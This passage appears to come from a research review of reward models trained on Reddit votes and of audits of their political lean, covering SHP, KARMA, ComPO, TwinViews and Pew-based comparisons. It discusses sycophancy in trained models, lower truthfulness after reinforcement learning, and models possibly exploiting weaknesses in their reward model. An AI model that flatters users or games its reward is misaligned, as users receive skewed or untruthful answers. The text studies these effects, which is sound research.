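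The closest evidence on values concerns an earlier stage of training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of language models, differ systematically in the values they favour. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. Preference training can therefore leave existing values partly in place. But language models learn from trillions of words or word fragments, whereas WorldPM's pairs contain about 30 billion, so a lean learned from votes may be less durable than one learned in pretraining. A lean in WorldPM could also come from Qwen2.5, the language model it is built on, rather than from the votes.

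Researchers could use the released models to separate some of these effects by measuring the score gap between matched political statements before and after each round of fine-tuning. In the example on Qwen's model card, three sensible tips for better sleep score 0.63 and a careless reply that suggests taking pills scores −1.64, a gap of about 2.3. A gap of 0.4, which a 60% majority produces when each label comes from one voter, would rarely make an answer as bad as the careless reply outscore a good one, but it could decide between two good answers.

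The forum stage can also change the behaviour of a language model trained with the reward model, even after two further stages of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models on Qwen's in-house preference data, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each for reinforcement learning on the language model QwQ-32B. The version trained with the forum-based reward model scored higher on in-house tests of code (64.5 against 56.6) and creative writing (78.1 against 73.5). The tests did not cover political opinions.

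## Reward models trained on Reddit votes, and what they do to a language model

WorldPM's main models were not trained on Reddit votes, which had transferred worst to other tests. Other researchers have trained reward models on Reddit votes. Two of these researchers then used theirs to retrain six language models in an experiment called KARMA, which comes closest to showing how a forum's votes affect a language model. An older public dataset shows that the results depend heavily on which votes a developer keeps.

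### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

Stanford researchers built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from 18 subreddits. It contains about 385,000 preference pairs, each consisting of a post and two direct replies. They chose large forums where they expected voters to reward helpfulness and where answers had some objective basis. Engineering, cooking and baking forums make up about 42% of the pairs, while r/askphilosophy and r/asksocialscience together make up 4%.

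The main exception is r/changemyview, with 11%. Posters there ask for disagreement, so a reward model trained on its votes may give higher scores to replies that disagree with the asker, the opposite of user sycophancy.

Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later. This makes the label better evidence of what voters liked, but voters may still have liked a comment because they agreed with it.

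The rule drops every pair that the earlier comment won, which could also change the balance of opinions. Suppose that comments supporting a rent cap beat equally good comments opposing it 60% of the time, regardless of order. If the supporting comment came first in 70 of 100 such pairs, the rule would keep 18 pairs won by the supporting comment and 28 won by the opposing one, so the majority's side would win fewer labels than the minority's. If the supporting comment came second in 70 of the pairs instead, the majority's side would win 42 labels and the minority's 12. SHP doesn't record which side a comment took, so the direction of any such effect is unknown.

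SHP also drops comments with a score below 2, so a dissenting comment that users voted down never appears, even as the less-preferred comment in a pair.

SHP's documentation warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. It also cites Muchnik and colleagues' work on herding, and cautions that models trained on SHP may not generalise to settings where people vote without seeing the current score. Models trained on one subreddit are also likely to do poorly on an unrelated one, such as cooking and cars. This fits badly with WorldPM's claim that preferences are "domain-agnostic", although WorldPM used different tests.

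The Stanford team trained two reward models, called SteamSHP, with 780 million and 3 billion parameters. The training data for both included comparisons of chatbot replies from an Anthropic dataset as well as Reddit votes.

According to the model card for *SteamSHP-Large*, the smaller of the two, Stanford NLP used only SHP pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, and at most five pairs per post. The model predicted 72.0% of test labels correctly. Its accuracy ranged from 66.6% on r/askbaking to 82.3% on r/asksocialscience, though the latter had fewer than 200 test pairs. The card warns that the model may pass on biases and misinformation from its data, and that models optimised for human preference can be "obsequious, at the expense of the truth". *SHP-2*, Stanford NLP's larger successor to the SHP dataset, has more than a million examples and adds data from Stack Exchange.

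The same Reddit votes can have opposite effects on different language models, so an experiment with only one model could be misleading. Cho and colleagues trained models on Reddit data from SHP and also tested them on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With ordinary winner-and-loser labels, Pythia 2.8B beat its earlier version in 55.9% of comparisons, but LLaMA 7B beat its own in only 32.7%.

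### How KARMA turns karma into a reward

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) wanted to teach language models to judge when a situation calls for humour, sympathy or restraint. They collected about 80,000 Reddit posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. For their main reward model, they removed subreddit names, posting times and authors, and reformatted each thread as a chat.

Comments were labelled one at a time instead of in pairs. A comment counts as "rewarding" if it scores at least 40% as high as the comment it replies to. This adjusts for community size, since a score of 20 is high in a small forum and low in a huge one.

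However, the rule makes the label depend on how popular the parent comment was. On the tenants' forum, a reply might need a score of 20 if its parent supported a rent cap and scored 50, but only 2 if its parent opposed the cap and scored 5. If people mostly reply to comments they disagree with, replies defending the majority's view would need lower scores to count as rewarding. But replies to popular comments also get more readers, which may offset some of this advantage. Comments on Reddit start with a score of 1, so a reply that nobody voted on would count as rewarding if its parent scored 1 or 2.

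The reward model is a version of LLaMA with 1 billion parameters. It reads a comment, along with the post, the parent comment and some competing replies, and outputs the probability that the comment is rewarding. It correctly classified 70.8% of comments it had not seen in training. Its AUC was 0.750, meaning it would score a random rewarding comment above a random non-rewarding one about 75% of the time.

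Scott and Roberts then used this probability as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, on six language models: two Falcon models, one LLaMA and three Pythias. The models replied to conversations from UltraChat, a set of ordinary chatbot dialogues, in one condition and to Reddit threads in the other. Both conditions used the same reward model, so in the chat condition Reddit could influence the language models only through the reward model's scores.

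### What changed in the six models

The table counts how many of the six models improved on each test, by the direction that Scott and Roberts treat as better.

| Test | Trained on chat data | Trained on Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 6 | 6 |
| Classifying sentiment | 5 | 1 |
| Stereotypes | 6 | 5 |
| Toxicity | 5 | 3 |
| Sycophancy | 5 | 2 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 3 |
| MMLU | 0 | 0 |

Humour scores rose slightly for every model. They ranged from 0.489 to 0.512 before training, from 0.500 to 0.528 after training on chat data, and from 0.500 to 0.535 after training on Reddit threads. If the scores measure how often a model can tell a joke from other text, the trained models were still barely better than guessing.

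Average toxicity fell from 0.073 to 0.050 in the chat condition. On Reddit threads, it rose for both Falcon models and LLaMA-8B but fell for the three Pythia models. Scott and Roberts attribute the increases to direct contact with hostile Reddit content. The models may have learned to respond to hostile threads with hostility. They weren't copying Reddit comments, because this kind of training rewards a model's own replies.

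The stereotype test, CrowS-Pairs, compares how probable a model finds a stereotyped sentence and a matching sentence that goes against the stereotype. Five of the six models already scored below zero, presumably because they favoured the sentences against stereotypes. If zero is neutral, the training moved them further from it, so it is debatable whether they improved. Racial bias was an exception to the general fall in scores, even in the chat condition, and Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward model itself caused it.

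The sycophancy test measures whether a model repeats a user's stated belief, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when it is inappropriate. In the chat condition, Falcon-1B's score fell from 0.482 to 0.383 and Falcon-7B's from 0.470 to 0.355. The Pythia models started near zero and moved by about 0.01, while LLaMA-8B rose from 0.998 to 1.011. The overall fall was not statistically significant. On Reddit threads, the Falcon models' scores fell much further, to 0.182 and 0.210, but the other four models' scores rose, with LLaMA-8B reaching 1.103.

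Scott and Roberts suggest that LLaMA-8B behaved differently because the reward model is also from the LLaMA family, which might make the reward model's weaknesses easier to exploit. That is possible, but the experiment included only one LLaMA language model, so there is no way to tell.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Higher scores are better on both.

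| Model | TruthfulQA: before | Chat data | Reddit threads | MMLU: before | Chat data | Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 | 0.393 | 0.391 | 0.369 |
| Falcon-7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.623 |
| LLaMA-8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 | 0.541 | 0.537 | 0.532 |
| Pythia-70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.195 |
| Pythia-1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
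| Pythia-6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.243 |

In the chat condition, every model's truthfulness score fell, while MMLU scores fell by at most 0.01. On Reddit threads, truthfulness fell for the Falcon and LLaMA models but rose for all three Pythia models. The results show a consistent drop only in the chat condition, although Scott and Roberts write in their abstract that KARMA "consistently" reduced factuality in all conditions.

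### When the reward model knows the forum

Scott and Roberts also trained a reward model that could see each comment's subreddit and posting time. It predicted karma better than the original reward model, with an AUC of 0.772 instead of 0.750, but training Falcon-1B with it gave worse results. Falcon-1B's sycophancy score rose from 0.482 before reinforcement learning to 0.593, whereas the original reward model had lowered it to 0.383. Toxicity rose from 0.058 to 0.100, and the small gain in humour disappeared.

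The results for Pythia-1B were less clear. Its humour score hardly changed, its stereotype score improved less than with the original reward model, and its sycophancy score was very slightly better. Its toxicity score was −0.018, which is strange because every other toxicity score in the experiment is positive. The comparison did not include TruthfulQA or MMLU.

Their explanation is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue instead of learning the intended skill. If the subreddit and the hour predict much of a comment's karma, the reward model may learn less about what makes a reply suit a conversation. But every reply to a given prompt shares the same subreddit and time, so these clues alone can't make one reply score higher than another. The shortcut would have to cause harm indirectly, by leaving the reward model worse at judging text.

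A simpler explanation might be that ordinary chats have no subreddit or posting time. If the second reward model also trained Falcon-1B on chat data, as the comparison with the first suggests, it was scoring inputs unlike its training data and might have applied some community's taste more or less at random. The result could also be chance, because the test covered only two small models and their results differed.

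Other work on Reddit votes suggests that posting time can help a reward model learn. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict which of two comments got more net votes in 45 subreddits. A model that read only the text averaged 80.9% accuracy, and one that also had information about time averaged 83.7%. Both had trained on comments from 2022. On comments from January 2023, the text-only model fell to 56.2%, barely better than guessing, and the model with time information fell to 68.0%.

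If time were merely a shortcut, a model that used it might be expected to do worse on new data. A model given the time a comment appeared can perhaps attribute some of the comment's votes to early exposure rather than to the wording. However, Li and colleagues tested predictions about Reddit itself, and Scott and Roberts's claim concerns behaviour elsewhere, so both could be right. The steep fall also suggests that much of what a text-only model learns from votes applies only to particular threads or to that year's news and jokes.

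### Matching a community on purpose

Some researchers give the reward model the forum's name so that it can learn each community's taste. For *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits, including 63 about politics. They used the same timing rule as SHP and required the preferred comment to have at least twice as many votes as the other.

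They trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name. They also used direct preference optimisation to train language models with and without it, and asked GPT-4 which response would get more upvotes in that subreddit. The last column of the table shows the results when they replaced the right name with a random one from the same group. All figures are percentages.

| Topic | Reward model accuracy without the name | Reward model accuracy with the name | Wins for the language model given the name | Wins for a random name over the right one |
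|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

In politics, the subreddit's name made the reward model only 0.8 points more accurate. One reason may be that the model can often infer the subreddit from the question. Kumar and colleagues found that the name helped their language model less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the post, much as the earlier model of pooled communities predicts. Many pairs may also contain two comments with the same opinion, so knowing the subreddit's politics wouldn't help to pick the winner.

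Giving the language model the wrong forum name hurt performance most on political forums, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to each political community. Human judges gave similar results for r/Conservative, preferring the responses of the model given the forum's name in 44 of 87 judgements and those of the model without it in 24, with 19 ties. Without the name, the model seems to have produced responses closer to an average of the political forums, which suited r/Conservative less well.

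These results are the best evidence from the Reddit experiments that a model can learn a community's opinions from its votes, but they don't prove it. The judges predicted which response would get more upvotes and did not record which side either response took. Kumar and colleagues say the better responses have a tone the community prefers, so the model may have learned how r/Conservative's members write rather than what they believe. Most of the judges were also not regular members. Li and colleagues also had difficulty separating style from values. In r/Conservative, training a model to recognise stylistic features raised its accuracy from 74.5% to 75.4%, and training it to recognise values such as tradition and security raised it by the same amount.

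Conditioning on the community gives a developer some control, because the same model can answer for r/Conservative or for a liberal forum, but it doesn't remove conformity within each forum. Kumar and colleagues warn that such models could reinforce echo chambers and marginalise people who disagree with their own community's majority.

### Does lower truthfulness mean conformity?

Scott and Roberts interpret the fall in truthfulness as a sign that social media rewards misconceptions. TruthfulQA tests for popular errors, so scores would be expected to fall if the reward model had learned to prefer whatever most people believe. They also argue that the models had not simply forgotten facts, because MMLU scores barely changed. That argument is reasonable for the Falcon and LLaMA models but not for the Pythias, which even before the training scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four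 options.

The scores are hard to interpret. Researchers usually report TruthfulQA as a percentage, but these scores are negative, and Scott and Roberts give no formula. They may be based on the log-probability that a model assigns to the correct answers. If so, a model that had learned to write in a chattier style could assign lower probability to the test's short, dry answers and score lower, without becoming any more likely to choose a false one. In the Reddit condition, Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B started almost six points apart and both finished at −5.4, which looks more like a similar change in how they write than a sudden gain in honesty.

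Reddit votes could also make a model less truthful by rewarding tone, even if the model doesn't conform to majority views. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while the annotators of two other preference datasets dislike them. A model that answers a factual question with a joke may say something false that nobody on Reddit believes.

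The experiment also does not show that Reddit's votes caused the lower scores. Scott and Roberts compared each trained model with its untrained version, but not with one trained the same way with a reward model from another source. Reinforcement learning on chat data might lower these scores with any imperfect reward. They also did not ask their reward model to score a popular misconception against its correction, which would have tested their explanation much more directly.

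Even a real preference for misconceptions would be only loosely related to a forum's prevailing view. Members of a science forum may upvote a comment that corrects an error most of the public believes, and the main reward model's input did not identify the forum a comment came from.

The fall in truthfulness is therefore weak evidence of majority conformity, and a change in style explains it at least as well. All the KARMA results come from one university team and from models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Scott and Roberts acknowledge that they did not test for political bias, so they could have missed even a strong slant.

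## Political and social lean measured in reward models

Scott and Roberts could have checked KARMA's reward model for political bias without training a language model. A reward model always returns a number, so an auditor can give it a left-leaning statement and a right-leaning one on the same topic and compare the scores. A chatbot asked about politics may refuse, hedge or change its answer when the auditor rewords the question, so someone has to interpret the reply.

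The two main audits of political and social lean tested public reward models, none of which was trained only on forum votes. They show what leans reward models in general can have and how hard it is to trace a lean to its source.

### Thirteen thousand pairs of statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used TwinViews, a dataset they created of 13,855 pairs of statements. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the pairs in batches of 50. Each pair has a left-leaning statement, a right-leaning statement and a topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement supports investing in clean energy because it will create jobs, and the right-leaning one says subsidies for clean energy distort the market.

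Three reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. One came from the RAFT project, one from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and the third was UltraRM, which has 13 billion parameters. Dividing the difference in averages by the spread of the scores makes models with different score ranges comparable. By this measure, the larger models leaned more strongly, but the models also differed in training data and method, so size may not be the cause.

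These scores measure political lean only if the paired statements are alike except in their politics. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement that was apolitical or assigned to the wrong side. They also had Gemma-2B, a small language model, classify every statement. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements expressed a conservative idea in language more typical of the left, such as one about parents' freedom to choose early education that fits their values. If reward models respond to such language, these statements would make the lean look smaller than it is.

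Differences in tone could have the opposite effect. In one published pair, the left-leaning statement says that public transport should be affordable because it reduces congestion and pollution. The right-leaning one says that investment in it "should be minimized" and that people should drive, without giving a reason. A reward model that gives higher scores to positive or well-supported statements would score the first higher regardless of politics. Fulay and colleagues write that they told GPT-3.5 to match the statements in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. They acknowledge that the statements may differ systematically in style and may have been influenced by GPT-3.5's own biases. Using thousands of pairs averages out odd wording in a few of them, but not a consistent difference in tone.

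### Why taxes and climate differ

The lean varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues used a regression to predict each statement's score from the reward model, the topic, the political side, and the combination of topic and side. The main effect was −0.516, so right-leaning statements scored 0.516 lower than left-leaning ones on the reference topic, which is unnamed in the paper. Each other topic has an adjustment that is added to this figure. The adjustment for taxation is +0.641, so right-leaning statements about tax scored 0.125 higher than left-leaning ones. For climate change it is −0.855, so right-leaning statements scored 1.371 lower.

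The adjustments alone are misleading. Immigration's adjustment is +0.167, which looks like a conservative lean, but its total is −0.349, so the left-leaning statements still scored higher. The table gives the totals for several topics. Negative numbers in every column mean that the left-leaning statements scored higher. The last column covers reward models that the team trained only on true and false statements.

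| Topic | Trained on preference data | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Animal rights | −1.359 | −0.013 |
| Renewable energy | −0.860 | −0.111 |
| Labour unions | −0.669 | −0.232 |
| Death penalty | −0.483 | +0.151 |
| Immigration | −0.349 | −0.101 |
| Taxation | +0.125 | +0.031 |

The two columns have different scales, so only the signs and the order of topics are comparable between them.

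Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.516 means a 63% chance of preferring the left-leaning statement, and the climate gap means about 80%. Both gaps are larger than the 0.4 that a 60% majority would produce when each label comes from one voter. These figures are rough because the regression pools three models, and a model with widely spread scores influences the result more. The reversal on taxation is also uncertain. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.12 for the tax estimate, so the preference-trained models may have had no lean on tax at all.

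The lean varies by topic, which is some evidence that it isn't only a matter of style. If GPT-3.5 had just written better statements for the left, the left should have an advantage on taxes too, unless GPT-3.5 wrote the tax statements differently.

### Reward models trained only on facts

Human raters' opinions could explain a political lean in models trained on their preferences. Fulay and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: TruthfulQA, which also appeared in the KARMA tests; FEVER, a set of claims about people and things from Wikipedia; SciQ, a set of science questions; and 4,000 simple statements generated by GPT-4 and Gemini, such as "orangutans are great apes". They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each dataset and repeated each combination with five different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations,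 the models scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones.

Political content in the datasets can't explain the result unless the team's keyword search missed a lot of it. The team read the matches from that search and found some political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. They removed it before training the models described here. A second search, with GPT-3.5, also found very little.

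Another possible cause was wording. Many of FEVER's false statements contain phrases such as "is incapable of" or "has only ever been". A reward model that learned to penalise such phrases might also penalise the statement that marriage should only be between a man and a woman. To test this, the team trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. If short phrases caused the lean, this model should have shown a similar lean. It did for the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, but not for the other three datasets. Short phrases therefore explain at most part of the lean. The simple model couldn't detect the tone or confidence of a whole sentence, so the test doesn't rule those out as causes.

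A third possible cause is Pythia, the family of language models that all 12 combinations started from, so the combinations are not 12 independent tests. Pythia may have learned from its original training text to associate left-leaning statements with some feature that also helps separate true statements from false ones. Fulay and colleagues could have estimated Pythia's contribution by training other Pythia models on randomly shuffled labels, but they did not report doing so.

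The results by topic also don't fit the idea that facts simply favour the left. Scientific findings clearly support one side of the political dispute over climate change, yet the truth-trained models' gap on that topic was close to their gap on the reference topic. The gap was much larger for labour unions, and the models favoured the right on the death penalty, although basic facts about science and celebrities don't settle either question.

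### Seven reward models and an American survey

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with people. The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, along with the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, region and party. Elle gave seven public reward models each question with its list of options and had them score each option in turn as the answer.

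Elle then turned the scores into percentages with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Four options that scored 2, 1, 0 and −1 would get 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. For questions with ordered answers, Elle compared these percentages with a group's answers using the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how many percentage points would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two sets match. Dividing this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracting from 1 gives an alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match.

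How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, a separate dataset with participants from several parts of the world, scores ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The models were more consistent in which American groups they matched better or worse, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Elle reports that the models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They were also relatively good matches for people with incomes below $30,000 and those who chose "Other" as their party, but not for people with more extreme political views.

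The finding about the South and education is less certain than the overall correlation suggests. The models agreed closely on the order of income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but much less on education (0.42) and region (0.45).

Elle also tried three ways of steering the models with a description of the person answering, such as "Answer the following question as if you were" in a certain age group. All three had small effects, and none reliably brought a model closer to the group described. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues found that adding a subreddit's name clearly changed the replies of a language model they had trained with those names. Descriptions may have little effect on a reward model that was not trained with them.

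Elle tested reward models for social stereotypes by giving them short contexts, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant continuation. The models shared no clear pattern. UltraRM preferred the stereotyped sentences for every demographic group, while several others showed almost no preference, even against the irrelevant ones. In Fulay and colleagues' audit, UltraRM was the largest model and had the strongest left lean. A reward model can therefore favour left-leaning policy statements and still prefer stereotyped sentences.

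### Can both audits be right?

A left lean and a close match with less educated Southerners seem hard to reconcile. The choice of models may explain some of the difference, since only UltraRM appears in both audits. Both also include an OpenAssistant reward model built on Microsoft's DeBERTa language model, but the versions differ in size and training data.

The audits also measure different things. TwinViews contains only political statements, while the Pew questions also cover topics such as whether robots will take over the respondent's job. Region and education aren't measures of ideology, and a group can lean left on some Pew questions and right on others.

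Another explanation is purely mathematical. Suppose a question has one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and the reward model scores the left-leaning answer 0.516 higher. Softmax converts this difference into 63% for the left-leaning answer and 37% for the right-leaning one. The table compares these percentages with those for three invented groups.

| Group | Choosing the left-leaning answer | Alignment with the reward model |
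|---|---|---|
| Committed liberals | 95% | 0.68 |
| People with mixed views | 55% | 0.92 |
| Committed conservatives | 10% | 0.47 |

The reward model prefers the left-leaning answer but most resembles the people with mixed views. Both audits could be describing it correctly.

A reward model with no preference between the answers would look much the same. Its equal scores would give percentages of 50 and 50, and its alignment with the mixed group would rise to 0.95. The scale of the scores can have a similar effect. Dividing the earlier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 by ten keeps the options in the same order but changes the percentages to 29, 26, 24 and 21. The model would then seem closely aligned with whichever group was most divided.

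This could explain why people at the ideological extremes matched poorly, and why different models ranked the groups in similar orders. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because seven models with nearly equal scores for every option should have agreed more closely on education. One could test this by ranking the groups by how evenly their answers are spread and comparing that order with Elle's. Elle does not report this comparison, so the match with less educated Southerners is only weak evidence of shared opinions.

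A reward model can closely match a divided group and still be unsafe to train with. Under a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), the reward gap of 0.516 would lead a language model that started with equal odds of either answer to give the left-leaning one more than 99% of the time, even though the reward model had seemed closest to people with mixed views.

### Reddit votes in the training mix

UltraRM learned partly from Reddit votes. Its developers trained one version only on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. For the main version, they added an equal-sized sample from three other datasets: SHP, Stanford's dataset of Reddit votes; Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies; and a dataset of human judgements of summaries. If the developers sampled the three evenly, about a sixth of the training pairs had labels from Reddit votes.

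The OpenAssistant model that Fulay and colleagues tested did not learn from votes. Its model card, OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2*, lists comparisons of answers written with a web browser, judgements of summaries, synthetic pairs and Anthropic's comparisons. The page for the smaller version in Elle's audit, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-base*, lists similar sources but not the Anthropic data. Many of the summaries in these datasets are of Reddit posts, but hired raters judged them, not Reddit users.

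The larger OpenAssistant model leaned left without training on any forum votes, so a left lean doesn't require them. Votes might still have added to UltraRM's lean, which was the strongest among the three models that Fulay and colleagues tested. But UltraRM was also the largest of the three, started from a different language model and learned from GPT-4's judgements. Few SHP pairs are likely to compare one political opinion with another, because the dataset's creators mostly chose forums where answers had some objective basis.

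Comparing the two versions of UltraRM would remove some of these differences, since both started from Llama 2. But the developers added Reddit votes, chatbot comparisons and summaries to the main version all at once. If that version leaned further left, the cause might be any of the three additions or less reliance on GPT-4. The other data could also offset the votes' effect. WorldPM would be a better test because its forum stage used only votes, but no one has yet measured its political lean.

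### Lean inherited from the language model

A lean could also come from the language model that a reward model is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found lasting differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. The researchers gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. In an example from the team's earlier work, a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

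Across the ten models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The researchers then trained reward models from both Llama and Gemma on the same set of about 77,000 pairs. The difference shrank early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through, without disappearing. In further experiments, removing most of it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the others after that much training, and another team's models showed a clear difference after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a training method that preserves more of the original language model, which may be why the difference lasted.

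The study attributes reward-model bias to pretraining and notes that Fulay and colleagues had left the source of political lean open. But it did not measure left-right lean, and its results for moral words show each model family mixing values associated with both sides. Moral psychologists generally find that liberals stress care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. In answers to positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

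Fulay and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models leaned further right before fine-tuning than after it. If Pythia also started further right, a simple inherited lean can't explain why its truth-trained versions favoured the left. Inheritance is more plausible for reward models built on a language model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, because that model could have picked up a lean from an earlier round of human labels. An auditor couldn't tell from the finished reward model which round of labels produced the lean.

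### Disputes over political tests

Many audits of language models use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on economic and social scales. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) argue that the test is not scientifically valid. Its makers have published little about how they developed or tested it. Some of its questions use loaded wording, and one is about whether astrology accurately explains many things.

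Faulborn and colleagues built an alternative to the Political Compass Test from the political questions in the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They tested 11 language models on 89 statements from the two sources, using 30 combinations of prompt and wording, and collected 88,110 answers. Some versions reversed a statement's political meaning so that a model that agreed with everything would not count as biased. The Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, and small changes to the prompts often changed the results. Even so, models fine-tuned to follow instructions generally leaned left.

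TwinViews avoids some of these problems. Its statements come in opposing pairs, so a reward model that gave high scores to every political statement would show no lean. It also doesn't require interpreting written answers, whereas Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of theirs because a classifier was not confident about their meaning. But its statements come from GPT-3.5 rather than a tested survey, and they reduce politics to a largely American left and right.

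An audit's result may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six language models leaned left by default on three standard tests. When the prompt identified the asker as a conservative Republican, their answers moved right, and the models that had leaned furthest left moved most. The paper interprets this as evidence that the models adapt to their audience and have no fixed ideology, but the furthest-left models may have moved most because they had more room to move right. Either way, one default score is a poor summary of a chatbot's politics. This may matter less for reward models, since Elle found that describing the person answering had little effect but did not test descriptions of the person asking.

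### Is a left lean inevitable?

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that training a model to be harmless and honest necessarily makes it lean left. Developers usually understand harmlessness as avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are central concerns of progressive politics. Their guidelines don't tell models to honour authority, loyalty or tradition, which matter more to conservatives. Honesty can have political effects too, since a truthful model will reject denials of climate change and vaccine effectiveness, which are more common on the far right. Hagendorff therefore thinks that researchers are wrong to treat the lean as a defect, and that removing it could make models less truthful and more harmful.

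Part of this argument is convincing. When one party disputes a well-supported fact, an accurate reward model will favour the other party's statement, and a developer who corrected for this would reward an error. Hagendorff concedes that many studies of political bias have poor methods and that language models lean right on some topics, but thinks too many studies have found a left lean to dismiss the result.

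The argument is weaker where the two sides disagree about what counts as harm. Opponents of a rent cap say it hurts people who can't find a home, while supporters say it protects people who might lose one, so an instruction to avoid harm doesn't decide between them. Hagendorff reaches the political conclusion partly by citing research that links left-wing governments to outcomes such as lower inequality and better public health. Much of that research is correlational, and using it to choose between policies requires a judgement about which outcomes matter most.

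Hagendorff suggests that truthfulness makes models lean left because it brings them closer to the scientific consensus, and cites Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained models as support. The results by topic don't show this. Those models leaned left most strongly on labour unions and right on the death penalty, and their lean on climate change was unremarkable. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open and warned that the models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth.

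Other evidence suggests that a model's lean can change. According to *POW* (2025), Rozado showed that fine-tuning on politically slanted text could shift a language model's ideology. Hagendorff could reply that a model shifted to the right would be less honest or less harmless, but that would have to be measured. Meta has said that it wants to remove the left lean from its Llama models so that they can explain both sides of a contentious issue. If the lean is inevitable, removing it should make the models less accurate or less safe, which can be tested.

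The argument also applies only partly to a vote-trained reward model, because forum voters don't follow a developer's guidelines on harm or honesty. The direction of any lean could therefore depend on the community. But if training on plain facts can make a reward model lean left, as it did for most of the Pythia models, a left lean in a vote-trained model could come from accurate answers as well as from the voters' politics. An auditor who found a left lean would have to check whether it followed the opinions of the communities that voted.

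## Tests that separate flattering the user from following the majority

A reward model could favour an opinion because it was common among the voters the model learned from or because the user holds it. Most tests of sycophancy change only what the user believes, so they can measure flattery but can't show whether the community's opinion also affects the score.

### Four combinations of user and community

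Suppose a reward model's score is a simple sum:

score = quality + u × (agreement with the user) + c × (agreement with the community)

Agreement is 1 if the reply takes the same side and 0 if it doesn't. The weight u is the strength of user sycophancy, and c is the strength of majority conformity. The table compares two equally good replies to a question about rent caps, one supporting a cap and one opposing it. It gives the supporting reply's score minus the opposing reply's score for three invented reward models.

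| User | Community | Difference | Flatterer (u = 0.4, c = 0) | Conformist (u = 0, c = 0.4) | Mixed (u = 0.2, c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a cap | Supports a cap | u + c | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Supports a cap | Opposes a cap | u − c | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Opposes a cap | Supports a cap | c − u | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Opposes a cap | Opposes a cap | −u − c | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

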